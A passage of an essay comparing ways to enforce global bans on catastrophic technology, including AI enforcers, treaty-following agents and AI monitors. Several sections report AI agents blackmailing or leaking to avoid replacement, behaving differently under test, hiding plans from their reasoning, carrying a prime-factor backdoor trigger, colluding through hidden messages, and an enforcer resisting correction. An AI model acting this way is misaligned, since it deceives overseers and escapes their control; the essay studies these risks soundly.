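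Voting cancels out random differences between copies, but it cannot correct an error they share. If the founders misunderstood how influenza spreads and taught the AI accordingly, all 99 copies would start with the same mistake.

The institution would also check the inspector by having a less experienced copy read a summary of its reasoning and say whether it broke a rule the founders never wanted broken. This could catch an inspector whose goals had drifted, but it might also condemn one that had learned something true. If the inspector discovered that such viruses were much less dangerous than the founders believed, a copy that still held the founders' beliefs might wrongly conclude that its goals had drifted. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, or even halt philosophy and technology. In this case,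 it might ban all such research on influenza, which kills several hundred thousand people in an ordinary year.

If AI systems can suffer, waking 99 of them to settle one dispute and erasing them afterwards might also be a serious moral wrong.

Finally, the enforcer needs force to carry out the ruling. If the copies forbid the experiment, robots might seal a freezer. If the laboratory's government sends troops to protect the freezer, the enforcer must be able to defeat them. It therefore has to stop every government from building an army that could defeat it. It may also have to prohibit AI systems more capable than its own, because its inspectors could not reliably tell what such systems were planning. The one-line ban on pathogens now also covers rival armies and better AI. Goertzel's nanny had a similar clause, the mandate to prevent technologies that threatened its work. A short list is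 most likely to grow through such a clause, since an overcautious enforcer could find a threat in encryption, space travel or a political movement that wanted to abolish it.

### Agents that refuse

A weaker design would not need an all-powerful machine. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that each state's AI agents should obey the state unless an order would breach a designated treaty. A state that wanted to breach the treaty would have to do so without their help.

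Suppose that the laboratory belongs to a government that has joined such a treaty, and an official tells an AI agent to order the DNA for the altered virus. In one version of the design, the agent would reason in writing before it acted:

1. It looks for ways in which the order, or its own plan for carrying it out, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the clause that might apply and works through the plausible meanings.
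3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach.
5. It refuses if that likelihood is above the "acceptable legal risk", and looks for a lawful alternative.

The treaty could set that level differently for different acts. To use invented figures, it might allow a 5% risk of breach in customs paperwork but only 0.1% in work on pathogens. An agent that estimated a 3% risk in each would file the paperwork but refuse to order DNA for the pathogen work. Checking every act in full would be slow and expensive, so agents would use rules of thumb for routine work, as law-abiding people do, or look up how other agents had handled similar orders.

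This arrangement spreads enforcement among many systems, so nobody could take over the world by capturing one of them, and a faulty agent in one country would not disable the agents in another. That advantage would shrink if most states used the same model, because a single flaw or attack could then compromise many agents at once.

Binding AI in this way could also help a rising state credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. War between rivals is more likely when it cannot make that promise. In the earlier numerical example, a declining state attacked because its rival could credibly offer it only 0.3 of a future prize. A binding offer of 0.5 would have prevented the war and still left the rising state better off than fighting. If most of a country's soldiers were machines that would refuse to break the agreement, its promise would be much more credible. MacAskill describes a strong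 form of this, in which two countries align all their military and police AI with a treaty. Each would need to verify that the other had done so, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work inside.

Agents without such safeguards might make treaties harder to keep. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe AI "henchmen" that are loyal to their state and indifferent to the law. Such agents would not leak to the press or fear prosecution, and they might break a treaty for their government's benefit without being told to. Other governments could not tell whether anyone had given the order, and would probably assume someone had. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines carried out requests to cheat much more often than people did. Many past abuses came to light because an official or a soldier refused to go along, so replacing those people with compliant machines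 would remove a check that treaties have relied on.

But an agent that refuses an instruction does not stop anyone else from carrying it out. The official could order the DNA personally, or use an agent in a department that the treaty doesn't cover. A government could secretly keep a few unbound systems. Inspectors would have less need to watch everything a state did, but they would have to verify that all its important agents were bound and stayed bound. The people in the apocalyptic residual, who would accept their own ruin to destroy civilization, would avoid any AI that might refuse them. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could require states to regulate private AI, or to have treaty-following agents police the rest. The second option would bring back an enforcer, though one for each country instead of one for the world.

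### Can a language model judge what is legal?

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this design rests on a misunderstanding of the technology. In their view, a language model predicts text and does not weigh legal risk as a judge does, so asking it to reason about a treaty before it acts is "merely advanced prompt engineering" in the hope that it will refuse. They would rely on access controls and on isolating agents from systems they should not touch. For example, an agent without the password to a DNA synthesizer cannot use it, whatever it concludes about the law.

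Critics are right that a written argument can't restrain an agent the way a lock can. Their point about prediction matters less, because a treaty's members need an agent that reliably reaches acceptable decisions, however it gets there. Access controls can block a known list of dangerous DNA sequences, but they can't recognize a weapon that nobody has thought of, or distinguish a vaccine trial from a cover story. The two methods would work better together. A DNA synthesizer could stay locked until several AI judges had approved the order, so that an agent couldn't start it just by convincing itself that it should.

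Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves report mixed evidence about AI's legal skill. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup moot court competition in international law, the scores ranged from average to nearly perfect, though judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organization. In a simulated war crimes appeal, GPT-4o, like law students but unlike professional judges, followed precedent and ignored sympathetic descriptions of the defendant. Whether GPT-4o's approach is a fault depends on whether an enforcer should show mercy.

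The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, which lawyers infer from what states do and what states believe the law requires. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. But when pressed to explain how they had reached those answers, the models revealed that they had done a general search of the literature, including reports by non-profit groups. An agent's account of its reasoning may therefore not describe what it did. Training can make this worse. When researchers penalized models for openly planning to misbehave, the models learned to leave the plan out of their written reasoning and misbehave anyway.

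Models also tend to produce the answers people want to hear. Two states' agents might each interpret an ambiguous clause in their own government's favour and produce a learned argument for that reading. Human lawyers do this too, which is why treaties often name a tribunal. But an agent better at law than its supervisors could invent excuses that no human tribunal would see through.

Maas and Olasunkanmi concluded that the agents of 2025 were probably too brittle and unreliable for the job. Most of this evidence comes from models that are well out of date, and legal skill has probably improved since. But greater skill does not guarantee that an agent will follow the rules, and it makes evasion harder to detect.

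### How reliably do models keep to rules?

Models sometimes break even plain rules. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading AI agents learned that a newer version would replace them, or that their company had changed their original goal. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often after direct orders not to. Other research they cite found that models can adjust their behaviour when they recognize a test, so a good score may overstate how well a model behaves otherwise. These results don't show how often an AI enforcer would disobey a clear instruction.

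A majority vote among copies would help if their failures were unrelated. If a model breaks a rule in 4% of cases and three copies fail independently, at least two would break it in only about 0.5% of cases. For a model that usually breaks the rule, voting would make the results slightly worse, raising a failure rate of 60% to about 65%.

But copies of one model are about as far from independent as judges can be. A 4% failure rate might mean that the model fails now and then in every kind of case, or that it always fails in one kind of case out of 25 and never in the others. Voting would help greatly in the first situation but not in the second, because every copy would give the same wrong answer.

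An enforcer would have a narrower job than the agents in those tests, and closer supervision, so it might perform better. But governments and criminals would spend years looking for situations in which it failed. Even a low failure rate would be too high without further checks. If agents made a million treaty-related decisions a day and got 0.1% of them wrong, they would make 1,000 errors a day.

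More thorough testing would help up to a point. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes simulating emergencies so realistically that the AI cannot tell whether it is being tested, and using tools that read its internal computations. But one kind of betrayal would escape any simulation. Suppose a dishonest developer built an AI to switch sides when shown the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who did not know them could never produce them, so they would never see the betrayal. A secret loyalty of the kind feared in AI-enabled coups might survive every inspection this way. The proposed answer is to supervise the AI whenever it receives a kind of input that testers could not have created, and to look for the hidden instruction inside the model itself, which nobody can yet do reliably.

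### A treaty that both sides' AIs wrote

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes the failure of an AI meant to enforce a treaty. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems have both acquired goals of their own without their makers realizing it. The two governments are close to war and want to end their arms race, but neither trusts the other. Their AIs offer to jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, whose first priority will supposedly be to enforce a peace treaty. Both countries replace their old systems with chips that can run only Consensus-1, moving in step so that neither gains an advantage. But Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

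The story is fiction and gives no evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it does identify a gap in the usual safeguards. Each government makes sure the other cannot cheat, and the chips work as promised. But both rely on AI to design the enforcer and to tell them whether it is safe, so the balance between the two countries does not protect them from their own AI advisers. Maas and Olasunkanmi raise a related concern that treaty-following agents might pass each other hidden messages and collude.

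Governments could reduce this danger by building the enforcer from weaker systems that people understand well, and by keeping their most capable AIs out of the design. That would take longer, and two governments close to war might not think they had the time. A joint enforcer would be easier to build in a calm decade, but governments would then have less reason to want one.

### Who may change the list?

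Goertzel considered what would happen if the nanny's makers found a mistake in its goals and the nanny would not let them correct it. He called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He proposed giving the nanny another goal, to be open-minded about the possibility that it had misread the others. He conceded that it might misread that goal too, and argued that this risk should be compared with the risks of having no nanny.

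An enforcer that nobody can change will keep its founders' errors for as long as it lasts. MacAskill's ghosts illustrate this problem. Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped write prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of more. A faithful copy of the founders would have defended that clause. But if people can change the enforcer, anyone who wants to rule the world has a good reason to capture the process of changing it.

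*AGI and Lock-in* suggests building an institution that resists every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as change through voting or moral reflection. MacAskill suggests something similar in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of his views that praises the American constitutional convention for locking in a process of deliberation instead of a particular outcome. He would also have several democracies write an AI's constitution together, because any one of them might well become authoritarian but they probably would not all do so.

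Even so, the freshly reset copies would remember nothing after the founding, which would make it hard for them to judge whether a later vote to change the rules was genuine. Suppose that forty years after the founding, a large majority of countries votes to permit ferret experiments in sealed laboratories. If the copies accept too little evidence of the vote, a forged one could repeal the ban, but if they demand too much, even a genuine vote could never repeal it. The electorate could also be manipulated. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AI beings they create, and perhaps of their own children. A ruler could then create voters who sincerely approved of him, so the rules would have to protect the makeup of the electorate as well as the voting process.

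Constitutions and treaties offer three familiar ways to manage change.

Requiring a supermajority to amend the list of prohibitions makes change difficult but possible. If two-thirds of the 193 members of the United Nations had to approve an amendment, 129 would have to agree and 65 could block it. This would protect good and bad rules alike from a passing majority, and the 65 smallest members, which contain only a tiny part of the world's population, could keep a bad rule in place.

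A **fixed term** ends the enforcer's authority on a set date, as Goertzel's 200-year limit would, so no mistake could outlast the term. But the dangers might still exist when the term ended, and a government that knew the date could prepare for years to make forbidden weapons as soon as it passed. A successor would have to take over before the old enforcer left, and whoever chose the successor would hold most of the power.

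An enforcer with a term limit might use its term to secure its hold on power. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for the way rulers who are secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40. If each period were twice as long as the last, seven of them would total 1,270 years. A term limit therefore does little unless someone else can remove the enforcer, which is hard to arrange when the enforcer is stronger than everyone else. The founders would have to make the enforcer willing to leave, and test that willingness while they could still correct it.

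A **sunset clause** makes a rule or power lapse unless people renew it. If renewal requires a supermajority, a minority can end a law by withholding its votes, whereas a supermajority rule for amendments lets a minority preserve one. A sunset clause would therefore be dangerous for the ban on pathogens, because 65 governments could end the ban by doing nothing. It suits the enforcer's own powers much better. The ban could continue until two-thirds voted to change it, while the power to search homes or restrict AI research would expire every five years unless two-thirds voted to keep it. If governments did nothing, the ban would remain and the enforcer would lose powers, but if it lost all of them, the ban would no longer protect anyone.

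Renewal can also become routine. The American Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Some of the others lapsed, but not until 2020.

*AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution's founders could begin with safeguards meant to last a few decades and extend them as people became surer of what they wanted. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes. But repeated extensions are also how a regime could reach escape velocity, and people inside the institution might struggle to tell careful founders from aspiring tyrants for the first few terms.

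An AI that enforced only a short list of prohibitions would still have to overrule governments, including elected ones, and keep doing so when they objected. For people to keep control of it, voters would have to be able to amend the list without the enforcer blocking them, or somebody would need the power to switch it off. Either power would let some group of people end the prohibitions, so the enforcer would no longer be impossible to resist.

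## How do the four arrangements compare on stability and liberty?

An enforcer that is harder to resist is more dangerous to freedom, but controls that reduce this danger usually also make the enforcer weaker against catastrophe. A small model can show how much of one risk is worth accepting to reduce the other.

### Free, tyranny, catastrophe

In each year of the model, the world is free, in tyranny, or in catastrophe. It is free if civilization survives and nobody rules the whole planet against its people's will, and in tyranny if somebody does. Catastrophe is permanent in the model. Dictators could still rule many countries in a world that counts as free.

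Let *c* be the chance each year that a free world suffers a catastrophe, and *t* the chance that it falls under a tyranny. If neither can be undone, the chance that the world is still free after *n* years is (1 − *c* − *t*)ⁿ. The remaining probability divides between catastrophe and tyranny in the ratio of *c* to *t*. The model also assumes, generously, that a tyranny always prevents catastrophe.

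Suppose a divided world has a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and a 0.05% chance of tyranny each year. A guarded world, with one irresistible enforcer, has a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of tyranny. All four numbers are invented. After a century, they give these results:

| | Free | Tyranny | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided world | 57.6% | 3.9% | 38.5% |
| Guarded world | 60.0% | 39.2% | 0.8% |

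The two worlds are about equally likely to stay free, because that depends only on the combined risk of catastrophe and tyranny, which is 0.55% a year in the divided world and 0.51% in the guarded one. The guardian has mostly replaced catastrophes with tyrannies. The guarded world is slightly better if the two outcomes are equally bad, but the divided world is better if a permanent tyranny is more than about 7% worse than a catastrophe.

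That comparison depends on which catastrophe people have in mind. Extinction is final, but civilization might recover from the death of 15% of humanity, which is enough to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. Someone could reasonably think permanent tyranny is worse than devastation on that scale but better than extinction.

### If tyrannies can end

Let *r* be the chance each year that a tyranny ends and the world becomes free again. A tyranny then lasts 1/*r* years on average.

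| Chance of recovery each year | Average length of a tyranny | Divided world free after a century | Guarded world free after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forever | 58% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 58% | 62% |
| 1% | 100 years | 59% | 73% |
| 5% | 20 years | 60% | 90% |

Recovery from tyranny barely helps the divided world, which rarely falls under one. Even if every tyranny ended immediately, the divided world would have only a 61% chance of being free after a century, because catastrophes would still happen. Recovery helps the guarded world more, because its main danger is tyranny.

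The difference grows with time. If recovery is impossible, both worlds have less than a 1% chance of being free after a thousand years. With a 5% yearly chance of recovery, the guarded world's chance is 83%, while the divided world's is still under 1%. On these numbers, a guardian would be much the better choice if people could remove it within a generation of its going bad, but hardly any better for freedom than no guardian if they could never remove it.

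### Which numbers can evidence inform?

The risk of catastrophe in a divided world is the easiest of these numbers to estimate, though still hard. The model uses 0.5% a year, the top of Hellman's range for full-scale nuclear war, which starts at 0.02%. Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century, which Jebari and Adler use, comes to about 0.18% a year if the risk is constant. Using that figure instead raises the divided world's chance of staying free for a century to 79%. A guardian whose tyrannies never ended would do as well only if its yearly chance of tyranny were below about 0.22%. With Hellman's lowest figure, the divided world's chance is 93%. The ranking of the arrangements can therefore change depending on which serious estimate is used.

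In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.005% a year, a tenth of the model's figure for a divided world. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would end eventually. But Caplan's estimate was for a regime that lasts at least a thousand years, not necessarily forever. His figure also includes futures in which no world government ever forms, so the risk once one existed would be higher. He worries that people who turn to world government for protection could bring about the greater danger.

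Nobody has run a world government, so the nearest evidence about its risk of tyranny comes from countries. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, described a model that estimates the risk of democratic breakdown from a country's income, growth, political history and neighbours. The estimated yearly risk in the United States reached almost 1 in 25 in the 19th century and was below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. The risk in Germany in 1932 was 78 times the 2016 American figure, and the risk in Chile in 1972, the year before Pinochet's coup, was 203 times. Assuming a constant yearly risk is therefore a great simplification.

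A low estimate may also give false comfort. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, has since found that American democracy is deteriorating at unprecedented speed. Its annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026*, counts 44 countries that are becoming less democratic, home to 41% of the world's people.

The evidence about recovery is better, though again it covers only countries. V-Dem's *U-turns*, a 2025 policy brief, counts 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. In 46% of them, democracy broke down and then returned, on average within about five years of the start of the decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country regained its former level of democracy once the decline had lasted more than ten years.

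These findings suggest that *r* is high at first and then drops almost to zero. If a captured guardian had a 10% chance of losing power in each of its first ten years and no chance afterwards, about 35% of captures would become permanent. The guarded world would then have just over an 80% chance of being free after a century, compared with 60% if no capture could be reversed. Safeguards that worked for only a decade could therefore provide most of the benefit of recovery.

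A world tyranny would probably be harder to reverse than a national one. According to the brief, many recoveries came about through independent courts, united oppositions and mass protests, often with foreign support. All of these would be weaker or absent under a world tyranny run by machines. A tyranny may also fall without freedom returning. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes and report that about half of all regime changes are from one autocracy to another.

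### Inspection and a bound AI in the model

A coalition under mutual inspection might reduce the risk of catastrophe less than a guardian would, but it might also create less risk of tyranny. If the two risks were each 0.1% a year, the world would have an 82% chance of being free after a century, even if no tyranny ever ended. A coalition could therefore do better than either a divided or a guarded world, even if it weren't the best protection against either risk.

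Coalitions also collapse. Suppose this one has a 2% chance each year of breaking up permanently and returning the world to its original divided state. It would have only about a one-in-eight chance of lasting a century. But if its collapse did not set off a dangerous race, the world's chance of still being free after that century would be 68%, ten percentage points higher than if the coalition had never existed.

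A bound AI fits the model less well, because much of its danger would come at the moment people gave it power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has the wrong goals from the start, and no risk afterwards. Over a century, that is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 0.1%. The one-time risk is much worse over the first decade, at 10% against 1%, but much better over a thousand years, when the yearly risk would accumulate to 65%. People who care mainly about their own lifetimes might therefore reject a bound AI that people who care about the distant future would accept.

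### Will people pay to enforce a rule?

Enforcing a rule takes effort and resources, and everyone would rather someone else did it. Economists study this problem with public goods games, in which players can put money into a common pool that grows and is then shared equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and taking a share of what the others put in.

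One such experiment let people choose whether to join a group with sanctions. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk 2007) describes it in detail, and Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach first published the work in *Science* in 2006. In each of 30 rounds, 84 people chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could fine or reward each other. They then decided how much of 20 units of money to put into the pool. Members of the group with sanctions saw who had contributed before deciding whom to fine or reward, and each unit they spent on a fine took three from the person fined.

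Only 37% of the players chose the group with sanctions at first. Its members fined each other so heavily that they earned an average of 38 units, compared with 44 in the other group. From the fifth round, however, big contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the group without them. By the last round, 93% of the players had joined the group with sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.4 units out of 20, while the few people left in the other group contributed nothing. Fines had become so rare that the contributors who imposed them earned only slightly less (under 2%) than those who did not.

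This is encouraging for mutual inspection, because the players created order with no authority above them. But they could survive several bad rounds while they learned, and a world learning to enforce a ban on pathogens might not survive the first. Also, no player could threaten to ruin everyone who imposed a fine, as a nuclear power could. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* found that players could also use fines to enforce harmful rules, in a game where contributing was wasteful.

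People may prefer to pay for a police force instead. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) put 100 people into groups of five. In each round, players could take a safe €0.40 or join a game in which they chose whether to put €0.50 into a pool that was multiplied by 3.1. In some groups, after seeing the contributions, players could pay €0.50 to fine one free-rider €1. In others, they could pay €0.50 in advance for a "police" that fined every free-rider €1 for each person who had paid. Eight groups had both options.

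When only free-riders faced fines, players used both kinds of punishment sparingly. After ten rounds, the rules changed so that people who contributed but did not help to punish paid the same fines as free-riders. In the eight groups with both options, most of a group's members then paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared.

The groups paid a high price for that order. If everyone contributed and nobody paid for the police, each player would earn €1.05 a round. If everyone also paid for the police, each would earn €0.55, hardly more than by sitting out. But a player who stopped paying while the other four continued would save €0.50 and owe €4 in fines, so nobody could stop alone without losing money. Traulsen and colleagues point out that a different design could have made the police cheaper, so we can learn little about real institutions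 from the size of the loss. Still, people can evidently become trapped in supporting an enforcer that costs more than they would choose to pay.

The police in that game were a fixed rule, so nobody could bribe them or take them over. Michael Muthukrishna, Patrick Francois and colleagues examined what happens when the enforcer is a person. Their 2017 paper appears with Muthukrishna (2018) in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*. In their experiment, 274 people in Canada played in groups of four to seven. Each round, a new, randomly chosen leader could use taxes to punish the others. In one version, players could also offer the leader money, which the leader could accept instead of punishing them.

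Allowing bribes reduced contributions by 25%. Leaders with more power to punish had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. In the game without bribes, stronger leaders had raised contributions where the pool grew slowly, but they lowered contributions once bribery was possible. A stronger guardian might likewise help or harm, depending on whether anyone could corrupt it. In the model, *t* may therefore rise as people give the guardian more power to reduce *c*.

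Showing players what the leader did raised contributions only when leaders were strong or the pool grew quickly, and even then not to the level reached without bribery. When leaders were weak and the pool grew slowly, showing everything had no effect, and showing only the leader's own contribution reduced contributions, apparently because people learned how little others were giving. Publishing an enforcer's conduct would therefore help most if people could punish what they saw.

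These experiments can show what people tend to do under simple rules, but they cannot supply yearly risks for the three-state model. The players risked a few euros or dollars, and none could destroy the game or remain leader for life. Guala (2010) warns that costly punishment clearly raises cooperation in the laboratory, but its effect outside is controversial. Institutions that people develop for themselves usually find ways to punish that burden the punisher little, and rely on members dealing with each other again. Muthukrishna and his co-authors also urge great caution in applying their results. The experiments are most useful as evidence against designs that assume too much, such as one that relies on every member accepting losses to punish cheats, or on a powerful leader ignoring bribes.

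### Strengths and weaknesses

The next table shows what each arrangement would do if it worked roughly as its supporters intend. The balance of power includes deterrence between rival AI projects.

| | Single guardian | Balance of power | Mutual inspection | Bound AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Undeterrable individuals** | Could police them everywhere | Each state polices its own territory, well or badly | Sets common standards, but may miss a small laboratory | Could stop them if it recognized the weapon |
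| **First strikes by states** | Could remove the weapons | Deters them while retaliation remains possible | Makes surprise harder and breakout slower | Could stop them if stronger than every army |
| **Harm by many actors** | Could tax or ban it | Each state gains by leaving the effort to others | Members can agree limits, but outsiders may ignore them | Stops it only if it is on the list |
| **Capture** | One takeover is enough | No central office to seize, but a rival might win outright | The inspectorate is a small prize, but strong members may collude | Its makers may give it hidden loyalties or wrong goals |
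| **Paralysis** | Rare under one ruler, common if many must consent | Normal, since nobody is in charge | Likely when a strong member cheats | Rare in enforcing the list, common in changing it |
| **Freedoms restricted** | Any the guardian chooses, as well as escape to another order | Few by the system itself, though foreign leaders hold everyone's lives at risk | Military secrecy and research in controlled fields | Forbidden acts, and probably rival armies and better AI |

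Only the guardian and the bound AI could reliably stop individuals who cannot be deterred, but doing so would also require their greatest restrictions on freedom. Bostrom suggests that if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people worldwide. A balance of power would not impose such a policy on the whole world, though frightened governments might each adopt it at home.

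Some harms from many small actors require far less policing. A government can limit greenhouse gases without watching every chimney, because dangerous amounts take years to build up and the government can penalize polluters afterwards. Bostrom contrasts this with a "runaway mob" that keeps growing because it kills everyone who refuses to join, so authorities would have to stop it early. The guardian's advantage in this row of the table therefore depends on the type of harm. For slow and visible harms, an agreement between states might be enough.

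In a divided world, states also compete for protection when a disaster strikes. Jebari and Adler point to governments that hoarded protective equipment and tests during the COVID-19 pandemic and spread false claims about foreign vaccines. They also cite Carl Sagan's argument that building a system to deflect asteroids could increase the danger unless global institutions gave countries reason to trust each other. Presumably somebody who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. A guardian could control such a system, but so could several governments that all had to approve its use.

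### A ban with deterrence behind it

States can combine these arrangements by agreeing to a verified ban or limit while keeping enough forces to deter attack in case the agreement fails. Washington and Moscow did this with their nuclear treaties, so each could still deter the other when New START expired in 2026.

Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, and deterrence fails to prevent catastrophe in 10% of breakdowns. The yearly risk is then 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, less than half the 0.5% in the model's divided world. But a cheat will choose the moment when deterrence is weakest. If deterrence failed in half of all breakdowns, the yearly risk would be 1%, twice as high as with no ban. At a 2% breakdown rate, combining a ban with deterrence is safer than the divided world only if deterrence holds in more than three-quarters of breakdowns.

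The two parts also conflict, because inspectors must be able to count weapons that an attacker must not be able to find. The nuclear powers solved this for submarines by having inspectors count launch tubes in port, which still allowed the boats to hide at sea. A ban on training dangerous AI has no such solution, since a hidden data centre would itself be the violation.

This arrangement would leave most people's lives alone and create no central army for anyone to seize, but it would add little protection against individuals who cannot be deterred.

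### An AI that reports while states keep the force

Another combination would give an AI the job of watching but not the power to act. The monitor would examine data from laboratories and computing centres, and report only whether somebody had broken a rule. Governments would decide how to respond. Whoever captured the monitor would control its reports but no army, and governments could replace it without defeating it.

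False reports could still start a war. In the earlier example of spies watching a rival's AI project, only about 15% of alarms were real. Suppose that rival states instead build two monitors as accurate as those spies, each detecting 90% of real violations and raising a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases, and that their errors are independent. If there is again a 1% chance of a real violation, the chance that a double alarm is real is

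0.01 × 0.9² / (0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.05²),

or about 77%. Requiring both alarms would miss 19% of real violations, compared with 10% for one monitor. The states could therefore send human inspectors after one alarm and consider force only after two. Just 1% of violations would escape both monitors, though inspectors would have to make a visit in almost 10% of innocent cases.

Keeping the monitors independent is the difficult part, as it is with a guardian's key-holders. A skilled cheat would look for a trick that fooled both monitors, and monitors that learned from each other's reports would become less independent over time. Rival states could reduce this problem by using different data and different AI developers, and by testing each other's monitors with staged violations.

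A monitor speeds up detection, but governments may still be slow to decide and unwilling to act. They could agree in advance that certain reports would trigger certain sanctions, but the more automatic the response, the more the monitor would resemble an enforcer.

How much it reduced liberty would depend on what it monitored and what it was allowed to report. A machine that monitored a few hundred large data centres would affect few people. One that monitored every home for signs of bomb-making would be Bostrom's Panopticon with a narrower reporting rule, and a later government might widen that rule. States could separate the two tasks by using a shared monitor for each other's largest facilities and leaving individuals to national police, who would follow common minimum standards.

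That division would suit the different kinds of danger better than one enforcer for everything. Bostrom's case for stronger policing covers only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and his case for global governance covers only conflicts that could devastate civilization. But both systems would miss some threats. For example, a state might run a weapons programme inside a private vaccine company, which the shared monitor would not inspect and the national police would have orders to ignore.

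## How could the world reach any of these arrangements without a disaster on the way?

States that expected a guardian to rule them might go to war before it was strong enough to stop them. The model of free, tyrannical and ruined worlds leaves out this danger because it starts with each arrangement already in place. If setting up an arrangement carries a one-off chance *x* of catastrophe, the chance that the world is free a century later is (1 − *x*) times the model's figure. That figure was 60.0% for the guarded world with permanent tyranny and 57.6% for the divided world, so the guardian loses its advantage once *x* is above 4%. If each tyranny had a 5% chance of ending every year, the guardian would keep its advantage until *x* reached about a third. For a coalition under mutual inspection that never broke up, the limit would be about 30%.

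### Russell's threat

In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the West to take a risk of this kind. He wanted a world government that had the most modern weapons but authority only over international security, and he saw Soviet refusal as the main obstacle. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed pressing the Soviet Union to accept international control of nuclear weapons, as under the Baruch Plan. In an October 1945 article, he proposed that America lead a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. He thought war would be justified if the Soviet Union still refused after time to reflect, and he added that a pretext "would not be difficult to find".

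Scholars disagree over whether this was a call for preventive war. Time quoted Russell as saying in November 1948 that the West must either fight Russia before it had the bomb or lie down and let it govern. David Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces that sentence to a newspaper report of a talk at Westminster School. Russell disowned it, and it does not appear in the published text of the talk. In that text he named three possibilities "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. He ruled out submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. But earlier in the talk he had hoped that a strong Western alliance would prevent war altogether.

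Blitz concludes that Russell publicly proposed a conditional threat, meant to prevent war. That is a fair reading of Russell's public statements, but such a threat keeps the peace only if the other side gives in. In May 1948 Russell wrote privately to an American correspondent that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He thought war would be worthwhile even though Western Europe would be lost to civilization for centuries.

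His later accounts conflict. In the 1950s he called the claim that he had supported a preventive atomic war a "Communist invention". When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated one, he replied, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He explained that he had wanted to put great pressure on Russia, and that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to carry it out. In his autobiography he said he had given the advice so casually that he soon forgot it, which is hard to believe because he had proposed it a dozen times. Hayhurst reports that he also called it "the worst thing" he ever said.

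Russell's reasoning depended heavily on a forecast. Let *q* be the chance of a later war if nobody makes a threat, and *L* the damage it would do. Let *s* be the chance that a threat starts a war now, and *E* the damage from that earlier war. If a successful threat would rule out the later war, making it reduces the expected damage only when

*sE* < *qL*.

In the early 1950s Russell put the odds of war at six to four, or 60%. If the later war would be ten times as destructive as an early one, *qL* is six times *E*, and the threat is worth making even if it is certain to start a war. If *q* is only 5%, the threat is worth making only if it has a less than even chance of starting a war. In 1948 Russell listed six possible futures and preferred a lasting division of the world into two blocs, but he thought it unlikely. That is roughly what happened, and then Soviet communism collapsed. One peaceful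 outcome doesn't prove that *q* was low, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone who would start a war based on such a forecast.

Albert Einstein proposed a gentler route at the time. He wanted to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it declined, to start without it and keep trying to win it over. Blitz doubts that this would have moved governments to give up much sovereignty, since they had accepted international organizations only after great wars. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could put Moscow in a position where it could not yield, even if yielding made sense. If he was right, Russell's threat would have raised *s*.

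### Acting before the danger is obvious

Russell was in a hurry because the American nuclear monopoly could not last, and it ended in 1949. Bostrom points out that a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning, which is another reason to act early. Governments need far longer than that to reach an agreement. Somebody has to explain why it is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up an institution. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom adds that the time available could be negative, if people can deny the danger until it is too late or if explaining it would teach others how to cause it.

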